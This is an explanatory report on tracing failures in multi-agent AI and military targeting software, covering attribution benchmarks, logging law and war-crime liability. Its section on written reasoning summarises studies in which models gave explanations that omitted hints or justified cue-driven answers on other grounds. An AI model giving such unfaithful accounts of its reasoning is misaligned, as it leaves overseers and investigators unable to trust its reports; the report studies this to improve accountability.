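The averages combine short and long logs, but accuracy was much lower on the long ones. With Sonnet 5.5, the CoLFA method found the right step in 52% of the logs from program-assembled teams, which average about nine steps, and in 33% of the Magentic-One logs, which average 52 steps. When Sonnet 5.5 read each Magentic-One log in one go, it found the right step in two out of 58. A better model was apparently not enough for long logs without a better way of organising them.

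Published scores can also depend on who runs the test. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* reports that its method identified the right agent in about 77% of the logs. When Luo and colleagues reran the method with two other models, they got 59% and 62%. The change of model may explain part of the gap.

Two newer tests are closer to a real investigation. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, which includes each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures, averaging 156 steps each. In one failure, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly room price for the price of two nights. A later check corrected a different part of the budget but not the room price. An old label on a building can survive several reviews in the same way.

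Zhang and colleagues' method identified the exact step in 24.1% of those failures and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always guessing the most common role for each type of task would score 40.3%, which makes the second figure less impressive. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared many systems on TraceElephant and found that different systems were best at identifying the responsible agent and the step.

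| Test | Failed runs | Highest agent or role score | Highest exact-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original 2025 study | 184 | About 54% | About 14% |
| Who&When, in Luo and colleagues' 2026 comparison | 184 | 69.6% | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant, in Su and colleagues' 2026 comparison | 220 | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| LongRCA Bench, across the two 2026 papers | 1,140 | 54.2% | 24.1% |

Software with these scores can give a programmer a useful hint about where to look, but the scores are much too low for an inquiry to accept its answer without checking it. On the longest logs, the best method picks the wrong step about three times out of four.

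### Planted errors

Some published scores are far higher. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 90.9% of 6,257 failures from a newer test, Who&When Pro. According to its abstract, *Who&When Pro* created failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, so the point where the failure began was known. The RecordRoute method scored only 27.1% on naturally occurring failures in TraceElephant.

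Planted errors may leave traces that ordinary mistakes do not. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the words that carried the content. Its accuracy fell to 49.0% on agent software it had not been trained on, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step. Guo and colleagues found a more obvious clue in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, where a progress record differed from the log only at the planted step. They removed this clue before testing.

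A military that tested an attribution tool on planted errors could therefore badly overestimate how well the tool works. Planted errors are still useful for training because they can supply thousands of examples with known answers. *AgenTracer* used planted errors and replays that changed part of a failed run to train a small model that beat much larger ones on Who&When.

### Complete logs, replay and disagreement

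Chen and colleagues also measured how much the missing parts of a log matter. With only the agents' outputs, their software found the right step in 17% of the failures. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised this to 30%. Letting the software rerun the task from a suspected step, with changes, raised it only to 33%.

So complete logs helped much more than adding replay to them did. An investigator with only a list of outputs is worse off than one with complete logs, and an investigator examining early NGC2, which kept no log of users' actions, would have been worse off still.

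Guo and colleagues tested whether knowing which earlier message each step relied on helps to find the agent that failed. These links alone gave mixed results. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points when the software also judged whether each agent had used its source properly. In one failure, a program correctly calculated that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the others passed the mistake on. An investigator could follow the links through every step, but would have to compare the program's output with the next agent's message to see which agent made the error.

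People also find this task hard. When two annotators labelled the same failure for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements and removed some unclear cases, but these figures suggest that many failures have no obvious single starting point. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a test that accepts several expert views of each failure.

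Which component is identified as the failure can also depend on how the decisive error is defined. Suppose an old database entry labels a school as a depot, and an analyst whose job is to catch such entries misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the entry is the decisive error because it came first. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable, so they would choose the analyst's missed check. Two honest investigators with the same complete log could therefore name different components.

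### Two models that each pass their tests

In this invented example, a detection model marks trucks in drone images, and its developers tested it on one image at a time. An activity model takes lists of detections and reports a convoy when it finds three trucks on the same road within ten minutes. Its developers tested it on lists in which each line was a different truck. Both models passed their tests with 98% accuracy.

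Suppose a milk truck appears in three images taken four minutes apart. The detection model correctly marks one truck in each image. The activity model receives the three detections and classifies them as a convoy, and an officer approves a strike.

| Detection model | Activity model | What the officer sees | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | A convoy of three trucks | Yes |
| Removed | On | Nothing | No |
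| On | Removed | One truck in each of three images | No |
| Removed | Removed | Nothing | No |

Removing either the detection model or the activity model prevents the strike, so an investigator who removed only one of them would call that one the cause. The strike needed both models, but assigning each of them 100% of the blame brings the total to 200%.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, adds the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. Here the whole difference appears when the last model is added, whichever model that is, so the method assigns half of the error to each. This does not help an engineer much, because the fault is in the hand-off, where nothing showed that the three lines described one lorry. Either giving each vehicle a number or teaching the activity model to recognise repeats would fix it.

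Removing one component at a time can also make it look as if no component caused the failure. Suppose an old database entry had separately marked the lorry's destination as a supply depot, and the officer would have approved the strike based on either that entry or the convoy report. If only one is removed, the strike still goes ahead because of the other. Their effect shows only when both are removed.

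Ten components give 1,024 combinations to try, and running each one 100 times to allow for varying answers takes 102,400 runs. Computers could do this for the software, but nobody can rerun the officer's decision, so the claim that the officer would have held fire after seeing a single lorry remains a judgment about a person.

### A model's written reasoning as evidence

A model's explanation of its answer is another output of the model, and it may leave out whatever actually produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process behind the answer. A system could easily store an explanation with every recommendation, but reading it may not spare an investigator the work of replaying the model's outputs.

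*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two experiments from 2023. In one, models picked an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then wrote reasoning that justified it on other grounds. In the other, researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the models could still reach the correct answer, so the written steps were apparently not essential to it.

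Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Its researchers added hints to the questions and found that when a model used a hint, its written reasoning usually omitted it. The hints were artificial, so this result alone does not show how often explanations mislead in ordinary use.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without using hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. An analyst could ask whether site A is more likely than site B to be a depot, then ask whether B is more likely than A. If the model answers yes both times, at least one of its explanations is unreliable. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not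 entirely faithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three models trained to reason gave much more faithful explanations than models without that training, though the researchers tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. It also describes research showing that an explanation can appear faithful and still omit a key factor. Another study it cites found that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in models whose weights anyone can download. A log should therefore keep both the reasoning and the answer where the supplier makes the reasoning available.

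A stored explanation is good evidence of what an analyst read if the log also shows that it appeared on the screen. Even a wrong explanation may account very well for the analyst's decision if it was persuasive. A stored explanation is much weaker evidence of what influenced the model. If it cites a 2023 database entry, an investigator can check that citation against the retrieved documents, but the entry may have influenced the model even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

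Asking the model months later why it called the building a depot is worse, because it would write a new explanation, possibly after reading about the strike.

Changing the input is a better test. Suppose the model describes a site as an active depot in 97 of 100 replays when its documents include the old entry, and in 12 of 100 when they don't. The entry clearly influenced the answer, regardless of how the model explained it. If the figures were 97 and 95, the investigator would have to look for another cause, perhaps another document that repeated the old label.

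## Rules on recording and investigating strikes

Investigators can replay a model or test its explanation only if the military has kept the right version, inputs and logs. No treaty specifically requires militaries to keep these records. International law does oblige governments to investigate suspected war crimes, and several governments have promised that their military AI will be traceable or auditable. But those promises mostly cover how developers build the software, not how people use it in a strike.

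### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 list "grave breaches", the most serious violations, such as wilfully killing people the Conventions protect. A state must search for anyone alleged to have committed or ordered one, and either prosecute them or hand them over to another state for trial. It must also act to suppress lesser violations. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international wars, adds certain indiscriminate attacks to the list and requires commanders to report breaches by their forces. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to investigate war crimes as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

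The treaties contain very little on how to investigate. In 2019, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss research institute, published *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, by Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons. These non-binding guidelines advise armed forces to record their operations, secure evidence at the scene, report incidents up the chain of command and assess allegations from outsiders. A suspected war crime calls for a criminal investigation, while an administrative inquiry may be enough for other violations. Investigators should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt.

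Thoroughness matters most for software, because the legality of an attack depends on what the people responsible knew, or could reasonably have found out, beforehand. In the hypothetical strike on a food warehouse, the evidence of what they knew or could have learned would be in the command's software. A military could guard the bomb site and still lose that evidence if the ranking tool overwrote its list the next morning.

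Additional Protocol I requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, but it does not require them to record what they checked. It also does not say how long such records must be kept, or who must keep them when allies share a system with each other or with a private company. A government could therefore open an inquiry, find the records gone and say that it had investigated, though this would be a weak defence if it had known that its systems routinely deleted them.

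States have accepted recording duties for other purposes. Under Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which the United States has joined, parties must record and retain information about the explosive weapons they use, as far as practicable, so that clearance teams can find the unexploded ones. This duty covers where a weapon went but not the reasons for choosing the target. After the Minab strike, American officials had information within hours about where the weapons went, but the public still has not learned why the target was chosen.

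### Four promises of traceability

In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI that an advisory board had proposed in October 2019. One is that AI should be "traceable". NATO adopted a similar principle in 2021. In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its internal directive on dependable AI, in November 2024.

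| Text | Main wording | Legal force | Does this wording require logs of use or set a retention period? | Does it reach decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principle, 2020 | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | Department policy | Neither | Yes, as part of all the department's AI |
| NATO principle, 2021 | AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment by allies | Neither | Yes, as AI applications |
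| Political Declaration, 2023 | Methods, data and documents "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | None; a political pledge | Neither | Yes |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Systems and outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Binding on ministry staff, not a law | Neither | Yes, as part of all defence AI |

All four are broad enough to include software like Maven, which is their main strength. The American wording and the Declaration call for auditable methods, data sources and design documents, so a developer could comply by keeping good records of how it trained and tested a detection model. Those records would not show which threshold an analyst set on the day of a strike, or whether anyone looked at the result. The early version of NGC2, for example, could have had excellent design documents and still lacked a user log.

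The American principle also mentions "operational methods", and the British one mentions outputs, so an official could cite either as grounds for requesting logs. But a supplier in a hurry could claim to meet the same wording without providing them.

JSP 936 is probably the most useful of the four in practice, because ministry staff have to follow it. None of the four gives the family of someone killed in a strike a right to see a log.

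### The EU's logging rule and its military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act shows that lawmakers can be more specific. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the log must show at least:

- when each use began and ended
- which reference database the system searched
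- the input that led to a match
- who verified the result.

The logs that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems contain close to what an investigator would want to know about Lavender or a detection model. Companies and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

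Article 2 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force searching a crowd for a suspect's face would have to keep a log, but an army searching for a person to kill would not. The exclusion exists because the EU's member states regard national security as their own responsibility, but the army's log is no less necessary.

The rule may still help indirectly. A product sold to both police and armies must meet the Act's requirements for its civilian use, so an army might receive it with logging already built in. The Act would not require the army to turn the logging on or keep the logs.

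Six months would also be too short for many strikes. The Sorgdrager commission began asking for the Hawija video more than five years after the attack, and the correction to the Minab entry was nearly seven years old when the missiles hit.

### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a January 2023 revision left its core unchanged. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected.

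According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces use it. These officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

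Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover decision-support software. They say policymakers have paid this software little attention because they assume it preserves human judgment, as a person still decides whether to fire. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this assumption is mistaken because the software has already narrowed the choices by the time that person sees them.

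The boundary can look arbitrary to an investigator. A drone that uses its own sensors to point out a truck to its operator may count as a semi-autonomous weapon. Maven does not count as a weapon if it draws a box around the same truck and sends the location to an artillery unit, though both systems could be wrong for the same reason.

There is a reasonable case for reviewing decision-support software less strictly than weapons. A person has a chance to catch the software's errors before anyone fires, and the Pentagon could not put every map and spreadsheet through a weapons review. But the software could still be required to keep a log, which is much less work than a weapons review.

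Pentagon officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. One told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive does not require manual control. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

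In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The memorandum does not mention decision-support software or logs. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update.

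The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. It could have issued one without announcing it, since a fiscal 2024 law requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change but does not require it to tell the public.

### Faster adoption and fewer people to assess the harm

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 had already stressed speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote two of its lines, "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A programme manager who has to choose between releasing a tool this month and adding a log first could easily read these lines as a reason to release it, although neither is an instruction to skip logging. Chiulli had blamed a similar rush for the gaps in NGC2 four months before the strategy.

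Trump's June memorandum also emphasizes speed. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum whose guidance, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, included independent evaluations, training and whistleblower protection, though agencies had wide discretion to waive these safeguards. The new memorandum's section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but does not mention investigating harm to foreign civilians.

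One clause directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The clause seems intended to stop suppliers from disabling or altering software during a war, but it could also help investigators. If officials kept the approvals, they would have a dated list of model changes.

In December 2023 the Pentagon issued a separate policy on harm to civilians, Instruction 3000.17. It sets out how commands should reduce, assess and respond to such harm, whatever software they used. Commands assess whether a military operation more likely than not harmed civilians, and they can do so without suspecting a crime. This is useful for mistakes like the one at Minab, which may be clear long before anyone can show what a particular officer knew.

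The instruction followed an action plan that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed in 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* notes that Austin built on the work of three predecessors, all of whom had served under Trump. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide* lists laws in which Congress requires reports on civilian harm and authorises payments to victims.

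The policy is still officially in place, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that its resources have "drastically diminished" since early 2025, though it gives no staff numbers. The officials who described the Minab inquiry to Bloomberg also cited cuts to civilian protection staff.

The workload has meanwhile grown. Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran. If the United States attacked half of them, and one attack in 50 led to a credible report of civilian harm, there would be 170 reports. If each took 40 hours to assess, ten full-time staff would need 17 weeks, and two would need more than a year and a half. By then, many short-lived logs would probably be gone.

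Lawyers disagree about the value of such policies. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, a panel discussion, some critics fear that voluntary policies could become legal obligations and restrict commanders, while others dismiss them as public relations. The American experience better supports the second view for now, because the Pentagon could cut the resources without repealing the policy.

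### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has used the annual defence authorisation act to regulate military AI. The fiscal 2026 act is law, and in July the House and Senate had separate versions of the 2027 act. They usually agree on a final text in December or January. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards.

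| Provision | Status | Record or rule it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Law | A notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1533 | Law | A standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028 |
| Fiscal 2027, House section 1502 | Proposed | Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
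| Fiscal 2027, House section 1524 | Proposed | An updated weapons policy with requirements for auditability and traceability |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate section 1647 | Proposed | Reviews of autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, and a repository of their failures |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate section 1653 | Proposed | Regulations that keep an accountable human chain of command for every use of force |

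The two provisions already in force would do little for a strike investigation. Section 1061 concerns weapons waivers from a directive that does not cover Maven. Section 1533 covers more software, but its deadline for assessing major systems is almost two years after the start of the war with Iran. A "major" system must also have at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a ranking tool that one targeting cell of 20 people built for itself might not.

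House section 1524 would close the gap in Directive 3000.09 by extending the policy to AI that is "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which describes Maven well. It also mentions traceability. But the House would leave the details to the Pentagon, which would have a year to write them and might simply repeat its 2020 principle.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Senate committee approved its version in July. The Senate text is more detailed and covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Its repository might still omit the most instructive cases. If Maven recommended the school in Minab because it had correctly read an outdated entry, a technician could honestly report that the software had not failed.

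Separate bills from three senators come closer to requiring a decision trace. According to Just Security, Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. Adam Schiff's would name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements and distinguish human actions from the machine's. But the bills give little guidance on which information the military must keep. A record of a targeting decision could be anything from the full set of documents, versions and screens to a single line with a name and the word "approved".

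In the meantime, the public learns about the use of AI largely by chance. In June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. He said that a government version of its chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. If these were the first 96 hours of the war, an investigator could not safely assume that Claude had produced every language-model answer in Maven then.

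### The September hearing

On 16 September, the day before UN investigators published their findings on Minab, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The commission is a bipartisan group of House members that examines human rights but does not write legislation. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), specifically mentions decision-support systems and lists five witnesses:

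- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston.

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the members human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The reported 20-second checks in Gaza lend some support to their concern. In a June briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch drew on its own earlier research into Israel's tools.

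The witness list includes nobody from the Pentagon, Palantir or a targeting cell. The members could hear informed criticism of fast approvals, but no witness could tell them how long approvals took in Iran or which logs the military had kept. The armed services committees are better placed to ask, because they write the defence bill and can call those officials.

### The UN talks after November

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the CCW, the convention that includes the rule on recording explosive weapons. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

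Supporters gave way step by step to win over Russia and the United States. By Thursday evening, there were proposals to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

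The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), reports that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the expert group will recommend whether the text should bind states. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, also blames both countries but says Russia was the one that held out over the final wording. The meeting was closed, so part of his account rests on what delegates said in the corridors.

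Even the original proposal might not have helped with most cases in this field, because the negotiations are about autonomous weapons, while Maven, the Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments: add decision-support systems to the existing talks, start a separate process for them, or take no special approach. The first would use an existing forum, but any rule on logs would face the same vetoes. A separate process could concentrate on problems such as overreliance, but it would have to start almost from nothing.

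The UN General Assembly could open treaty talks by majority vote, so no single state could block them. But Russia and the United States could refuse to join the treaty, and it would then not require them to keep a log.

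## Responsibility when no single decision-maker can be shown

A mistaken strike can have legal consequences even if no treaty required anyone to record it. Courts can punish people for war crimes, commanders can be held responsible for crimes by their troops, and a state can owe reparations for what its forces did. These forms of responsibility depend on different facts, so a missing record may prevent one from being established without affecting another.

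Courts have given little guidance on how this works with AI. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025), a reply to a defence of autonomous weapon systems (AWS), found that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI targeting software. This section therefore uses a hypothetical case.

### Five contributors to one strike

In the invented bombing of a food warehouse, the target database called the building a military vehicle depot until 09:20, and an officer approved the strike at 09:31. Suppose that the bombs killed 12 workers and that five parties contributed:

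- The database owner, who runs the office that maintains the target database, had received the correction six weeks earlier and left it in a queue.
- The software supplier had sold the command a ranking tool that copies the database once a night and does not show how old an entry is.
- The analyst had asked the language-model assistant about the site and passed on its answer, "an active depot".
- The approving officer permitted the strike.
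- The commander had ordered that depots already in the database needed no fresh check.

A drone image from the previous day, stored in the target folder, showed workers unloading flour, but nobody opened it. The attackers had therefore not done everything feasible to verify the target, so the strike was unlawful. That failure alone does not make anyone guilty of a war crime. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains in a study of autonomous weapons that war-crime provisions do not punish a failure to take precautions, though a prosecutor could use one as evidence of intent.

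### What the accused had in mind

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to show a prohibited act, such as directing an attack at a civilian building, and a guilty state of mind, which is harder to show here. Additional Protocol I requires that the accused acted "wilfully". The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires "intent and knowledge".

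| State of mind | What it would mean for the officer | Is it enough for a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wanted to hit a civilian building | Yes, under both treaties |
| Indirect intent | Was practically certain that the building was civilian | Yes, under both treaties |
| Recklessness | Saw a real risk that it was civilian and took that risk without justification | Yes under the Red Cross's reading of the Protocol; disputed under the Rome Statute |
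| Negligence | Never considered the risk, though a careful officer would have | No, under both treaties, though some national laws punish it |

Most of the argument is about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness and says that the ICC confirmed this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, found that several international courts had accepted recklessness, though not consistently. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) points out that the case for including it depends mainly on the judgments of international tribunals, while states are primarily responsible for trying such offences. The UN mission's finding on Minab relies on awareness of a substantial risk, which is part of this dispute.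 The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Rome Statute, so their own military law would usually apply.

Armies tend to treat such cases as matters of discipline. An American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 staff and patients. The military disciplined 16 people and charged nobody. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) argues that the killings were reckless or negligent but not intentional. It quotes John Sifton of Human Rights Watch, who called the lack of charges "inexplicable" and said there were precedents for prosecuting recklessness.

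Recklessness requires that the accused saw the risk, which is harder to prove when software is involved. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, says that even this lower standard might not be met in most cases where people and machines work together. An officer who trusted the ranking tool completely could have a better defence than a colleague who had doubts but went ahead anyway. A prosecutor would therefore want the officer's training records and any briefing on how often the tool was wrong.

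Suppose a briefing had told the officer that one in ten depot listings was out of date. Each strike would then carry a 10% risk of hitting the wrong building. If the officer approved 100 such strikes and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be above 99.99%. That looks like practical certainty, which would count as indirect intent. But the officer would not have known which building was the wrong one, and a trial normally concerns a particular attack. How a court would treat such knowledge is unsettled.

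### The record that each finding needs

| Contributor | Possible finding | Record without which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Database owner | Committed a crime by failing to act | The date on which the owner read the correction, and proof that the owner knew of a planned strike |
| Software supplier | Assisted a war crime | Messages showing what the company knew and what it was trying to achieve |
| Analyst | Recklessly contributed to the attack | The documents behind the assistant's answer, and any warning on the screen |
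| Approving officer | Knowingly attacked a civilian building | What the officer's screen displayed at 09:31 |
| Commander | Failed to prevent a subordinate's crime | Earlier reports of outdated entries, and proof that a subordinate committed a crime |

Lawyers disagree about when doing nothing, as the database owner did, amounts to committing a crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) says that liability for omissions seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks by the death or serious injury they cause, while the Rome Statute prohibits directing the attack. The owner could therefore be prosecuted for the 12 deaths under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute, and only if the owner wilfully left the correction in the queue.

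Of the five, the supplier faces the least risk of criminal liability. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The company meant to help an army find depots. Even an email in which its engineers discussed the missing dates would show only that they knew of a defect.

The analyst could argue that people in a long chain have to rely on each other. SIPRI accepts this up to a point, since nobody who carries out an attack can know everything. The defence would be much weaker if the assistant had retrieved a document marked "unverified since 2023" and the analyst had read it, but nobody could establish that without the retrieved documents.

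### What the officer could have known

Many lawyers would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. SIPRI notes that this standard is still debated, but its purpose is to stop a court from judging an officer by information that emerged only after the attack.

A record of the officer's screen could therefore help either side. If it shows "food warehouse" at 09:31, it is strong evidence that the officer knowingly attacked a civilian building. If it shows a page that loaded at 09:12 and still showed "military vehicle depot", it largely clears the officer of doing so knowingly. Without a record, a court should acquit because of reasonable doubt, but an innocent officer would have no way to end the suspicion and could lose a career over it.

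Information can be reasonably available to an officer even if it isn't on the screen. The drone image was in the target folder, and opening it might have taken ten seconds. The officer could be innocent of any crime and still have failed to do what was feasible. If the image had been in another agency's system, as the correction to the Minab entry was, it would be much harder to call it reasonably available. The kind of target matters too. SIPRI suggests that attackers may be able to rely more on automated information for a purpose-built base than for an ordinary building that is military only because of its current use.

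### Command responsibility

Under the Rome Statute, a commander is criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one for the officer, so command responsibility may seem to resolve cases with many contributors. SIPRI reports an argument that commanders could count as negligent if they knew of a software update that would make a weapon more accurate and did not install it.

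But a commander can be held responsible for failing to prevent a crime only if a subordinate committed one. If no subordinate had a guilty state of mind, the commander's carelessness is not enough. In the warehouse case, the missing record of the officer's screen could therefore protect the commander as well, even if emails proved that the commander had heard about outdated entries for months.

Scholars disagree about whether to treat the machine as the commander's subordinate. Those who object that software has no intent and cannot be punished seem right, because calling a ranking tool a soldier would not give it a state of mind for a court to examine. The commander's order to skip fresh checks is better evidence because it is the commander's own act. The order might justify dismissing the commander, but to prove a war crime the prosecutor would still have to show intent, or recklessness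 where the court accepts it.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's actions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. He thought that officials should still answer for their own contributions. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers. She added that developers treat bugs as inevitable, that people blame the computer, and that companies own software while disclaiming liability for it.

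Hathaway and Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe the same thing in air strikes. The person who estimates casualties may feel the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, while the commander may believe the strike was within the limits and based on good information.

When several people are involved in a strike, it can be impossible to convict anyone even though one of them is certainly guilty. Suppose investigators know that exactly one of five people saw a correction and let the strike go ahead, but have no evidence of which one. If each is equally likely to be that person, the probability of guilt is 20% for each, and no court could convict any of them.

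A different argument, the responsibility gap, concerns machines that learn. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine can fully predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine could not fairly be blamed, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) extends the gap to a person who relies on an algorithm, because that person may also lack the state of mind that the crime requires.

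The warehouse strike could have happened without machine learning, because a nightly copy of an old database would have misled the officer just as well. Most of the difficulty in assigning responsibility therefore comes from the number of people involved and the rules on intent.

### A gap in the law and a gap in proof

These arguments often confuse two problems that need different remedies. One way to separate them is to ask whether anyone would be guilty if there were a perfect record of the strike.

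If the perfect record shows that the officer read "food warehouse" and approved anyway, the law already covers the case. A real investigation would fail only because nobody had kept the display log, a gap in proof that better records could close.

Suppose the record shows that nobody read the correction in time. The owner was slow, the supplier left out a date, the analyst trusted a summary, the officer did not open an image and the commander wanted speed. Each was careless and 12 people died, but negligence is not a war crime under either treaty. More logs would only add evidence that nobody had committed one. Closing this gap would require a change in the law, or a decision to seek something other than a criminal conviction.

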